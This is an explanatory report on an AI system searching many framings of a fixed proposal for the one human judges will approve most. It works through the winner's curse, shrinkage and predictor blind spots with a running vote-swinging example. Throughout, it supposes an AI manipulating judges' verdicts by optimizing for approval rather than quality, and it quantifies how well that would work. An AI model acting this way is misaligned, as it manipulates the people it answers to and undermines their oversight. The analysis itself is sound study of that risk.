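# How prediction error limits an AI that searches for the most persuasive framing

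## Framing effects and the search for the best presentation

People often choose differently when the same options are described in different words. Psychologists call this a framing effect, and it gives whoever writes the description some influence over the choice. An AI system that pursues human approval could write thousands of descriptions of one plan, estimate how favorably people would respond to each, and present the one with the highest estimate. But the highest estimate is partly the result of errors in its favor, so people respond to that description less favorably than predicted. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. How much influence the system gains from its search depends on how well it can predict people's responses.

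No known paper sets out this whole argument. Its parts appear in decision analysis, statistics, research on framing and persuasion, and work on what happens when developers optimise an AI system against a learned model of human ratings.

### The disease problem

The standard demonstration of a framing effect comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs to fight it. A group of 152 students read that one program would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students read the same choice described in deaths. Under one program 400 people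 would die for certain, while under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the certain option. Saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, so both groups had the same options, and the wording alone changed the share choosing the certain one by 50 percentage points.

Tversky and Kahneman used "frame" to mean a decision-maker's picture of the problem, which depends on the person's habits and norms as well as on the text. Because the search here is over texts, this report uses a narrower term, *framing*, to mean one way of presenting a fixed set of options and facts. Two framings may differ in wording, order or emphasis, but not in content. The *judge* is the person or panel whose decision the presenter wants to influence, and the *verdict* is what the judge chooses or approves.

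Researchers have disputed whether the disease problem meets this definition. The psychologist David Mandel suggested that the effect is a linguistic artifact, because readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, in which case the two versions state different facts. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson tested this idea in a replication, described in their 2013 Data Colada blog post *Exactly*, and found that the effect persisted with precise wording.

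The size of the effect is less certain. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated 13 psychological findings with 6,344 participants in 36 samples, and the disease problem was among those that held up. The political scientist Brian Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, notes that the effect they found was only 53% to 67% as large as the original. Gaines ran his own version on 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020, replacing the disease with a choice about loosening coronavirus restrictions. The gap between the two wordings shrank to about 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Most other replications from the same year found clear effects, and nobody has established why his did not. He had slightly changed the "saved" version, which made it easier to see that the two options had the same expected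 value, but answers to the "deaths" version differed most from the original results. The case is discouraging for anyone who hopes to predict framing effects, because the most studied framing in psychology nearly vanished after an adaptation that looked harmless.

Framing effects also occur outside gambles with lives. McDonald and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found that positive or negative wording shifted moral judgments by about half a standard deviation when separate groups read the two versions. They also found signs that journals had favoured positive results, and correcting for this lowered the estimate.

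### Preferences that form when someone asks

Framing effects are easier to explain if people often build a preference when asked, out of whatever considerations the question brings to mind, instead of consulting a finished ranking of their options. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed two decades of evidence for this view in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). In one experiment, players in a Las Vegas casino considered a bet with an 11-in-12 chance of winning 12 chips and a bet with a 2-in-12 chance of winning 79. When asked which bet they preferred, they split about evenly. But when asked for a minimum selling price, 87% of those who had just chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot. Players seem to focus on the odds when choosing and on the size of the prize when pricing, and neither answer is obviously their real preference.

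Whoever words the question influences the judge by helping to determine which considerations the judge weighs, and a judge with no settled view has little basis for resisting the suggestion. Slovic describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument about medical consent, which holds that a doctor who lays out the options for a patient helps to construct the patient's preference, and should do so consciously and without domination.

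The influence of framing has limits. Slovic also cites market experiments in which repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency made such reversals disappear. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) place people's answers on a spectrum from those with no opinion behind them to genuine preferences, which tend to stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings. How much the judge reads may matter too. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), students who opened at most one card of extra information showed a 19-point gap between gain and loss wordings, while those who opened more showed no clear gap. But the students chose how many cards to open, so those who opened more may have differed in other ways. Framing should therefore have the most influence on unfamiliar, value-laden questions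 that a judge answers once and quickly.

### From one framing to the best of thousands

Researchers designed the two versions of the disease problem to contrast, so an ordinary rewording of an ordinary proposal will usually shift a verdict much less. The *amplification* claim is that a search through thousands of framings may still find one that shifts it a lot.

As a running example, suppose a large panel must decide on a plan that needs 50% approval. Under average wording, 45% of the panel approve. The *margin*, the distance the verdict must move to change the decision, is therefore 5 points. An AI system writes N versions of the proposal, called *candidates*, all with the same facts. A candidate's *true effect* is the average change in approval it would cause among real judges, compared with average wording. Some candidates help and some hurt. The *spread*, written σ_T, is the standard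 deviation of the candidates' true effects, which is 2 points here.

These figures are invented to illustrate the claim. If true effects follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of candidates move approval by less than 2 points in either direction. About one in 160 gains 5 points or more, which is at least 2.5 standard deviations above the average. A writer who produces a single version will almost certainly lose the vote, but about 60 out of ten thousand versions would win it. The table gives the true effect of the best candidate, averaged over many such searches.

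| Candidates (N) | True effect of the best candidate | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 45.0% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 48.1% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 6.5 points | 51.5% |
| 10,000 | 7.7 points | 52.7% |

The gains slow down quickly. Going from one candidate to a hundred adds 5 points, but going from a hundred to ten thousand adds only 2.7 more. So the search helps "a lot" only compared with using a single framing, and whether the gain matters depends on the margin. In this example, a plan that starts at 45% passes, but one that starts at 30% still fails. The table also assumes that the system can tell which candidate is truly the best, which it can't reliably do when its predictions contain errors.

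### Siren worlds

The worry about searching for whatever looks best to people predates current language models. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Stuart Armstrong (2014) imagined an AI that designs possible future worlds and submits them to human inspectors for approval. A hostile AI could design a "siren world", which inspectors find irresistible but which hides terrible suffering. A wide enough search for the world that people rate highest can also find a siren world without a hostile designer, if one is among the possibilities. Even when nothing terrible is hidden, the search will favour what Armstrong called marketing worlds, in which everything serves to impress the inspector. He proposed searching less hard, for example by taking the first world that passes inspection instead of the one that scores highest.

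In Armstrong's scenario the worlds vary, whereas a search over framings keeps the plan fixed and varies only its description. A second difference came up in the comments on the post. A reader asked how anyone could search through possible universes, and suggested that the danger was overfitting, which is when a model fits the random noise in its data. Armstrong replied that the two were close but not the same. The search he had in mind succeeds at its target, but that target is human approval rather than a good world.

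A search that uses *estimates* of approval optimizes for approval instead of quality. It also partly fails to maximize approval, because it favors framings whose approval it has overestimated. This second problem gives the people being persuaded some protection from the first.

### Why the search needs a predictor

Framings are far easier to search than universes. A language model can write ten thousand versions of a one-page proposal with little compute. The hard part is finding out how each version would affect the verdict.

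Testing different versions on the judge stops working almost immediately, because by the second version the judge already knows the facts and can see that only the wording has changed. Gaines repeats Kahneman's story about public-health officials who responded with "embarrassed silence" when they learned that they had answered the two versions of the disease problem inconsistently. A judge who has noticed the framing no longer responds to it as a fresh reader would. In many cases, the judge also decides only once.

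A searcher can test versions on other people instead of the judge, but testing all ten thousand this way is impractical. In the running example, measuring approval of one version to within a standard error of 1 point takes about 2,500 respondents, so testing every version on new respondents would take about 25 million. A searcher could perhaps test a few finalists on people, but would have to choose them with a method that needs fewer resources.

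The *predictor* is a model of human response that gives each candidate a *score*, its predicted effect on the verdict, before any judge sees it. One way to get a predictor is to train a reward model, as developers already do in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for shaping the behaviour of language models. People compare or rate a language model's outputs, the reward model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. A searcher could train a reward model on past responses to proposals and apply it to new wordings.

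Ghafouri and colleagues warn that reward models may learn the effects of wording and presentation along with people's actual values. Those effects are useful to an AI searching for a persuasive framing, though they are a source of error for a developer who wants to know what people value. The researchers also found that, in two datasets of human ratings, removing the raters who contradicted themselves most shifted average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale and changed the majority's view of whether content was harmful for 18.6% of the prompts. This is a problem for the searching AI, because the predictions of a model trained on such data depend heavily on whose answers were included.

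The alternative is to have a language model play the respondents. The searcher describes a person to the model, shows it a candidate and asks for that person's verdict, then repeats this for many simulated people and averages the answers. This requires no new training, and simulated respondents don't get tired or remember earlier versions. But language models respond to wording differently than people do. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports that switching to a logically equivalent prompt raised the share of responses choosing a particular option from 4.3% to 68.8%. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a model named Jev chose the certain option in all 500 answers when the options were worded as gains and in 485 of 500 when they were worded as losses, whereas people tend to take more risks under the loss wording. Both experiments measured the models'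 own choices, and a model may predict people's choices well even if its own choices differ from theirs. Still, the results are a reason to check a simulated panel against a real one.

### Framing and persuasion

Most messages that try to change a verdict do more than reword the facts. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" for any influence on beliefs or actions that a person could in principle resist. This includes rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information. A persuader may thus add, omit or distort facts, while framing in the narrow sense keeps them fixed.

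The literature does not draw a clear boundary between framing and other kinds of persuasion. Nelson, Oxley and Clawson (1997), in *Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects*, distinguish framing from theories of persuasion that concern changes in belief. Yet Druckman (2001) found no consensus on what a framing effect is. Scholars of politics, for example, apply the term to news stories that present a Ku Klux Klan rally as a question of either free speech or public safety, and such stories can differ in content as well as emphasis. Druckman also concluded that citizens mostly use frames competently and with good reasoning, so a response to framing does not by itself show that the judge was fooled.

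Much of the evidence on how people respond to AI-written messages concerns persuasion in the broad sense, not framing alone. Whether the candidates differ in wording or in argument, a searcher who picks the highest score favors candidates whose scores are too high by chance. But messages that can introduce new facts have more ways to differ than rewordings of the same page, so their effects probably vary more. Experiments on persuasion are therefore likely to overstate how much a search over framings alone could gain.

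## The winner's curse and how much of an apparent gain is real

Prediction error can make one option look better than the others even when all are equally good. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies what happens when a decision-maker estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. In its simplest example, three options are each worth zero, and an analyst estimates each one with an independent error that follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to get 0.85 less than estimated. The expected shortfall is 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

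If ten rewordings make no difference to anyone, the predictor will still rank one of them first, and that one will usually have a positive score.

Options of equal value are an extreme case. Smith and Winkler also considered three options whose true values are evenly spaced. As the spacing grows, the best option has the highest estimate more often and the expected disappointment shrinks, though more slowly than they first reported. The original figures came from a faulty simulation, and *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced them. When the options are one standard deviation of the error apart, the best one has the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54 instead of the 0.22 originally printed. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07.

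The effect can occur whether or not the errors follow a bell curve. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that compares the winner with the truly best option, which may be the same option. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, or it would not have won. The winner's true value is at most the best option's true value. So the winner's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is at least as large as the best option's error. If the estimates are right on average for every option, the best option's error averages zero, so the winner's error averages zero or more. The winner's average error is above zero whenever errors sometimes put the wrong option first.

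### Auctions, regression to the mean and exaggeration

Smith and Winkler called the effect the optimizer's curse, but many later authors call it the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions. Thaler (1988) recounts that three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield described the auction version in 1971. Several companies bid for the right to drill on a piece of land that is worth the same to all of them. Each has its own expert's estimate of the value, and the company with the most overoptimistic expert tends to win. It may then pay more than the land is worth or just earn less than it expected, and Thaler counts both as versions of the curse.

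In the auction, many bidders estimate one value, whereas in a search over framings one predictor estimates many different values. Nobody pays for the winning framing, so the only part of the curse that carries over is that the winner tends to fall short of its estimate. A sensible bidder allows for the curse by bidding less, at the risk of losing the auction, but a searcher who knows about it will usually still do best to pick the framing with the highest score.

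Regression to the mean is the broader tendency for anything with an extreme measurement to be less extreme in reality, because an unusually large error probably contributed to the measurement. The framing with the lowest score is therefore usually less harmful than predicted. Errors cancel out across all candidates, but not when a searcher always picks the one with the highest score. The more candidates there are, the larger the error in that score is likely to be.

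A predictor that exactly doubles every effect has a different fault. The winner's score is twice its true effect, but the winner is still the best candidate, so the searcher loses only an accurate forecast. Tests on randomly chosen candidates would reveal the exaggeration, because those with a true effect of 2 points would score 4. A predictor with purely random errors would pass the same test, because those candidates would score 2 on average, and its overstatement would appear only when the searcher picks the highest-scoring candidate.

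Errors common to all candidates don't affect the choice either. If the predictor overrates the plan by 3 points, every version of the proposal scores 3 points too high and the ranking stays the same. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher of the two is too high on average. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, and the curse disappears. A search over framings therefore depends on how well the predictor distinguishes one wording from another, and a predictor could be poor at this even if it is excellent at predicting which proposals people like.

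### Deriving the real gain

The size of the effect is easiest to work out when everything follows a normal distribution, the technical name for the bell curve. Let T be a candidate's true effect, which has a mean of zero across candidates and a standard deviation of σ_T. The candidate's score S is the true effect plus an error E:

S = T + E

The errors also follow a normal distribution, with mean zero and standard deviation σ_E. They are independent of the true effects and of each other. Since the variances of independent quantities add up, the standard deviation of the scores is

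σ_S = √(σ_T² + σ_E²)

Because σ_S is larger than σ_T, the candidates look more different from each other than they are. The predictor's *accuracy*, written ρ, is the correlation between score and true effect across the candidates. It is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for one whose scores are pure noise. In this model, ρ equals σ_T/σ_S.

The next ingredient is how far the top score rises above the average. Let κ_N be the expected value of the largest of N independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The largest draw is below some number x only if all N draws are, which has probability Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single draw is below x. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the largest draw, and its average is

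κ_N = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where φ is the density of the bell curve and the integral runs over all values of x. There is no simple general formula for κ_N, but computers can evaluate the integral easily. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, lists the expected distance between the highest and lowest of N draws, which by symmetry is twice κ_N. For 100 draws the distance is 5.015, so κ_100 is about 2.51. Smith and Winkler's 0.85 is κ_3. Because the scores have standard deviation σ_S, the winner's score is on average σ_S·κ_N above the mean.

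Only part of this lead is real. Among candidates with a given score, the average true effect is a fixed fraction of that score. The fraction is the covariance of score and true effect divided by the variance of the scores, which is σ_T²/σ_S², or ρ². Multiplying the winner's average score by ρ², and using the fact that σ_S = σ_T/ρ, gives the *real gain*, the amount by which the winner's true effect exceeds that of an average candidate:

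real gain = ρ² · σ_S · κ_N = ρ · σ_T · κ_N

The rest of the winner's score is the *overstatement*:

overstatement = (1 − ρ²) · σ_S · κ_N

A searcher with a perfect predictor would gain σ_T·κ_N, and prediction error removes a fraction 1 − ρ of that. This fraction is easy to confuse with 1 − ρ², the fraction of the *predicted* gain that is false. With an accuracy of ρ = 0.5, a searcher gets half the gain possible with a perfect predictor, but only a quarter of the predicted gain.

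Breeders use the same formula to predict how much a population will improve when they breed from its best members. *Resource Allocation for Maximizing Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain of Genomic Selection* gives the response to selection as the product of selection intensity, accuracy and the standard deviation of breeding values. If the breeder keeps only the single best candidate, the selection intensity is κ_N. Personnel psychologists reached a similar result for hiring tests. Brogden (1949) explains in *A New Coefficient* that the correlation between test score and job performance directly measures the efficiency of selection, provided that the two have similarly shaped distributions and that average performance rises linearly with test score. The loss of 1 − ρ therefore requires these two conditions, but not necessarily bell curves.

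### The running example with an imperfect predictor

In the running example, the plan starts at 45% approval and needs 50%, and the true effects of the framings have a standard deviation of 2 points. If we assume for illustration that the predictor has an accuracy of 0.5, its scores have a standard deviation of 4 points.

With 100 candidates, the winner's score averages 10 points, so predicted approval among the panel is 55%. Its true effect averages only 2.5 points, so actual approval is 47.5% and the plan fails. A perfect predictor would have found a candidate with a true effect of 5 points. With 10,000 candidates, the winner's score rises to 15.4 points, but its true effect is only 3.9, compared with 7.7 for a perfect predictor. Searching 100 times as many candidates therefore raises the predicted gain by 5.4 points but the actual gain by only 1.3.

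The table shows the real gain in points for different accuracies.

| Accuracy (ρ) | 10 candidates | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

In this model, searching more candidates always helps if the accuracy is above zero, with the same diminishing returns as for a perfect predictor. A common approximation for κ_N is √(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. It also grows slowly, but it is too high. At 100 candidates it gives 3.03 instead of 2.51, and at 10,000 it gives 4.29 instead of 3.85. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* treats it as an upper bound that is very inaccurate for small N, and *Sharp fixed n bounds and asymptotic expansions for the mean* (2014) recommends abandoning it as an estimate unless N is "fantastically large".

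Improving prediction often helps more than enlarging the search. With 100 candidates, raising the accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 1.5 points, slightly more than keeping the accuracy at 0.5 and searching 10,000 candidates would add.

All these gains are measured against an average candidate, which may be worse than the text the searcher started with. If the plan's authors had already found a wording 2 points better than average, the search through 100 candidates would improve on it by only half a point. In practice, a text that has already been improved can be hard to beat. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving math problems. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites, depending on the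 setting, improved on the version they were meant to replace.

### How many candidates it takes to cover the margin

To win the vote, the searcher needs a real gain of 5 points. With a spread of 2, this means that κ_N must reach 2.5/ρ. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, provide a formula that works for up to 100 million draws:

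κ_N ≈ (0.2069 · ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴

Solving it for N gives the number of candidates at which the winner's true effect averages 5 points.

| Accuracy (ρ) | κ_N required | Candidates required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | about 100 |
| 0.9 | 2.78 | about 220 |
| 0.8 | 3.13 | about 670 |
| 0.7 | 3.57 | about 3,300 |
| 0.6 | 4.17 | about 37,000 |
| 0.5 | 5.00 | about 2 million |

More candidates can easily make up for a modest loss of accuracy, at least when an AI system can write and score them with little compute. Below an accuracy of about 0.6, the number of candidates needed becomes enormous. At an accuracy of 0.4, even 100 million candidates would yield an average gain of only about 4.6 points.

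These figures are averages across winners, but a vote depends on a single winner. With an accuracy of 0.5, the true effects of winners vary by nearly 2 points around their average, because the score only partly predicts a candidate's effect. A searcher has roughly an 8% chance of picking a winner that gains at least 5 points with 100 candidates, and roughly a 26% chance with 10,000. With a perfect predictor, the chance would be 46% with 100 candidates and practically 100% with 10,000. A search using a mediocre predictor therefore usually falls short of the 5-point margin in this example, but it is still far more likely to succeed than a single version, which has a 1-in-160 chance.

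The last rows of the table deserve little trust. Reaching an average gain of 5 points at an accuracy of 0.5 requires a winner whose score is five standard deviations above the mean, and nobody can check whether the bell curve still holds that far out. Even if researchers measured the true effects of 1,000 framings on real people, the largest and smallest would typically lie only about 3.2 standard deviations from the average. Distributions that look similar near the middle can have very different extremes. In Gwern's simulations of a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve, the maximum of 10,000 draws averaged about 50, some 22 standard deviations above the mean. For a normal distribution, the figure is 3.85. Unusually large extremes help the searcher if they occur in the true effects and hurt it if they occur in the errors.

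The table also treats all candidates as independent. Two million versions of a one-page proposal would include many near-copies, which add almost nothing to the search, so the effective number of candidates would be smaller than the number written.

For less extreme searches, the formula has been reasonably accurate. Hu and Tang scored every rewritten instruction on 600 test questions that had not been used in the original selection. They repeatedly split these questions in two, picked the best of each batch of rewrites using one part, and measured its lead over the batch average on the other part. When they used only 16 questions to pick the winner, its lead on the other questions was between 1% and 51% of its apparent lead, depending on the setting. The normal model predicted this fraction with an average error of about 6 percentage points across nine settings and a range of test sizes.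 It overestimated the fraction where a few rewrites had extreme effects, and using the actual distribution of effects cut the error to about 3 points.

This is a check of the arithmetic more than a forecast, because Hu and Tang took the model's inputs from the same data. The errors in their study also came from small samples of test questions, so they were close to the random noise that the model assumes. A model that predicts human responses may make systematic errors, which would fit that assumption less well.

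### Overstatement and regret

A large overstatement doesn't mean that the searcher made a bad choice. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this point in a 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, where he locates the curse in the overoptimistic estimate and not in the decision. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the quantities involved, in the context of companies that test several versions of a product and adopt the one that does best. They distinguish between:

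- the *selective* winner's curse, which is the winner's estimate minus the winner's true value, and corresponds to the overstatement above
- the *global* winner's curse, which is the winner's estimate minus the true value of the best option
- *regret*, which is the true value of the best option minus that of the winner

By definition, the selective curse equals the global curse plus regret. The averages below are in points, for the running example with an accuracy of 0.5.

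| | 100 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's score | 10.0 | 15.4 |
| Overstatement (selective curse) | 7.5 | 11.6 |
| Global curse | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Regret | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Real gain | 2.5 | 3.9 |

Regret and real gain are equal here only because the accuracy is exactly one-half. In general, regret is (1 − ρ)·σ_T·κ_N. Both grow with the number of candidates, so a larger search finds a more persuasive framing but also leaves a wider gap between that framing and the best one available.

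For the same reason, it matters little whether the searcher finds the best candidate. In Gwern's simulations, a predictor choosing among 100 candidates needs an accuracy of about 0.91 to have an even chance of ranking the truly best one first. As the number of candidates grows, the chance of ranking the best one first approaches zero for any accuracy below 1, but the average true effect of the top-scoring candidate keeps rising. A predictor's failure to identify the most persuasive framing is therefore very weak evidence about how much influence it provides.

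In real selection problems, the winner's score can be severely overstated even when the regret is small. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, compared eight configurations of the same language model on 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. When each configuration got its own 8 questions, the winner's score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by 18.9 percentage points on average. The regret, the gap in true accuracy between the best configuration and the winner, was only 2.5 points. The winner's score therefore overstated its own true accuracy by 21.4 points. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the winner's score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by only 3.1 points, and the regret fell to 0.4. Each configuration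 then had eight times as many questions, and an unusually easy or hard set affected all of them together.

The configurations differed enough in quality that even a crude test rarely led to a bad choice. Choosing a framing by its predicted effect is harder if the rewordings differ by only a point or two.

Overstatement does not by itself protect the people being persuaded. With an accuracy of 0.8 and 10,000 candidates, the winner's score in the running example averages 9.6 points and its true effect averages 6.2. The real gain is smaller than predicted but still enough to win the vote. The size of the real gain relative to the margin limits the searcher's influence.

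### Correcting the forecast without changing the choice

A searcher that knows how accurate its predictor is can remove the overstatement. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with prior knowledge of what such options are usually worth. In the normal model, this correction is *shrinkage*, which pulls every score toward the average of all candidates. Since the average is zero here, the searcher multiplies each score by ρ². At an accuracy of 0.5, a winning score of 10 becomes 2.5, which is the winner's true value on average.

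The same candidate still wins, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. The real gain therefore stays at 2.5 points. Shrinkage can change the winner only if some scores are shrunk more than others, for instance because the predictor is less reliable for unusual wordings. Berman and colleagues note that regret depends only on which option the decision-maker picks. In their simulations, picking the option with the highest uncorrected estimate kept regret lowest.

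An accurate forecast is still useful to the searcher. In the example with 100 candidates, the uncorrected scores put approval at 55% of the panel, so the vote looks safe. From the corrected forecast of 47.5%, the searcher can see that it will probably lose and might do better to delay the vote, improve the predictor or change the plan.

A forecast can also be too high when the searcher has only one candidate, if it goes ahead only when the score is high enough. Suppose a writer drafts a single version and calls the vote only if the predicted effect exceeds the 5-point margin. With an accuracy of 0.5, this happens about 11% of the time. In those cases the predicted effect averages 6.9 points and the true effect averages 1.7. Hu and Tang describe the same problem in systems that accept a change only if it appears to be an improvement. Multiplying by ρ² corrects these forecasts as well.

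Choosing the highest value after shrinkage does not bring the winner's curse back, provided that the adjustment is right. One commenter on the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it should, since the adjusted values are also estimates. But the adjusted values are right on average among candidates with the same *score*, including the highest score. The original scores are right on average among candidates with the same *true effect*, which doesn't prevent the curse because the searcher can't see true effects and chooses by score.

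It also means that the correction doesn't depend on the number of candidates. A score of 10 shrinks to 2.5 whether it was the best of 100 or came from the only version written. *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's* (Senn, 2008) examines this puzzle, which goes back to the statistician Philip Dawid. The number of candidates affects how likely a score of 10 is to turn up, but once it has, the number gives no further information about that candidate, at least if the searcher already knows how true effects and errors are distributed.

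That last condition is demanding, and Senn finds that the conclusions depend to a disturbing degree on the prior assumptions. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of their spread is real. Scores with a standard deviation of 4 points could come from true effects with a standard deviation of 2, in which case a score of 10 shrinks to 2.5 and the vote is lost. They could also come from true effects with a standard deviation of 3.5 and much smaller errors, in which case the same score shrinks only to 7.7, which is enough for a comfortable win.

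Hu and Tang had each rewrite's results on each test question, so they could estimate how noisy the scores were and how much shrinkage to apply. They subtracted the variance due to noise from the total variance of the measured effects and treated the remainder as real. With 16 test questions, the winners' uncorrected leads were too high by 5.0 points on average, and shrinkage reduced the error to 0.6, though the estimates from single runs were imprecise.

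An AI searching over framings has no record of its predictor's mistakes unless it tests some framings on real people. Asking the predictor again, or averaging the answers of many simulated readers, shows how consistent the predictions are, but a predictor can make the same mistake every time.

Comparing the winner's score with a second predictor's may not solve this problem either. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They constructed the data so that no assignment method could do better than chance, but the standard approach, which uses predictive models both to choose the assignments and to estimate their benefits, produced estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published studies of real refugee data had reported gains of 22% to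 75% with similar methods. The researchers also found that 53 of 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the journal *Management Science* had evaluated their results this way.

Some of those papers tried to avoid the curse by training one model to make the choices and another, on separate data, to evaluate them. Bastani and colleagues show that this works if the only errors are random noise in the data, but can fail if both models have the same bias. Two models of human readers could easily share a bias, for example if both were trained on similar text and overrate formal prose. The second model would then repeat the first one's mistake, and the searcher would discover it only from the verdict.

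## Which prediction errors matter, and when more search backfires

The formulas so far assume that every candidate's error comes from the same bell curve and is unrelated to its true effect and to the errors of other candidates. No real predictor fully meets these conditions. Some departures leave the choice of framing unchanged, others reduce the gain from searching, and a few make the gain shrink as the search grows.

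### Errors and features that candidates share

An error that is the same for all candidates doesn't change their ranking, but it matters when the searcher compares the winner with text from another source, such as the plan authors' existing wording. Suppose the predictor overrates AI-written text by 3 points. If the winner is really 1 point worse than the authors' version, it will appear 2 points better.

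Hu and Tang studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and measured how much error the rewrites in a batch share. Only 44% to 60% of the error variance in a rewrite's measured advantage over the current instruction was specific to that rewrite. The rest was common to every rewrite in the batch.

Candidates can also share much of their true effect, which reduces the effective N. Suppose all ten thousand versions are light edits of one draft, and features inherited from that draft account for three-quarters of the variance in true effects. The standard deviation of true effects among the edits is then 1 point instead of 2. Searching them with even a perfect predictor would gain only 3.9 points, about as much as searching 23 unrelated versions.

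### Unequal reliability

A predictor is usually less reliable for unusual framings, and picking the highest score favors the framings with the largest errors. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points for 90 conventional framings and 6 points for 10 unusual ones, while true effects vary equally in both groups. The best conventional score averages 7.0 points, of which half is real. The best unusual score averages 9.7 points, of which only a tenth is real. An unusual framing therefore usually wins, with a true effect of about 1 point, although the searcher could have gained 3.5 points by considering only conventional framings. Shrinking each score according to its own reliability would fix this, but that requires knowing which framings the predictor scores less reliably.

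*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) constructs a more extreme case, in which high scores mislead even though each framing's score is right on average. In the units of the running example, the predictor makes no errors on framings with a true effect of more than 2 points in either direction. On all other framings, its errors have a standard deviation of 4 points. Framings that score 4 points have an average true effect of 1.7 points, but the average falls to 0.9 for those that score 6 and 0.6 for those that score 8. Mediocre framings are so much more common than excellent ones that those with large positive errors fill most of the top of the ranking.

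As selection becomes stricter, the average true effect recovers towards 2 points, the highest true effect in the mediocre group, because the better members of that group need slightly less luck. More searching cannot raise the average past that limit. Kwa and colleagues state instead that the average goes to zero.

### Blind spots

A systematic blind spot is an error that recurs whenever a candidate has a particular feature. Suppose the predictor adds 4 points to any version that ends with an appeal to urgency, even though the appeal has no effect on real readers. If a tenth of the candidates contain such an appeal and the predictor's accuracy is otherwise 0.5, the winning version will contain it about half the time in a search of 100 candidates and about 80% of the time in a search of 10,000.

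A second search with new drafts will tend to find another appeal to urgency if the errors come from a blind spot, whereas if they were random, the new winner would probably have different features.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length to explain how reward models can acquire blind spots. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to reward length itself. Selecting the answers it scores highest then produces longer answers that are no more informative. The paper reports that optimized language models had written very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

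### Inconsistent judges

People sometimes respond differently to the same text on different days. This noise is in the verdict rather than the predictor, so it does not add to the winner's curse when the searcher picks a framing. But it limits what a predictor can learn from past verdicts and makes accuracy harder to measure. Suppose each framing is tested once, on its own day, and approval varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1 point for reasons unrelated to the wording. Even perfect scores would then correlate at only 0.89 with the measured results.

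More data can compensate for random inconsistency. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained predictors on up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a large reward model, then repeated the experiment with random noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. With the noise, the gain from selecting with these predictors still grew with the amount of data along the same kind of curve, though the fit was slightly looser. They suspect that noisy labels require more data before the curve becomes clear. But more data does not remove inconsistency that follows a pattern. If tired raters prefer short texts, for example, a predictor trained on their ratings may learn to overrate short texts.

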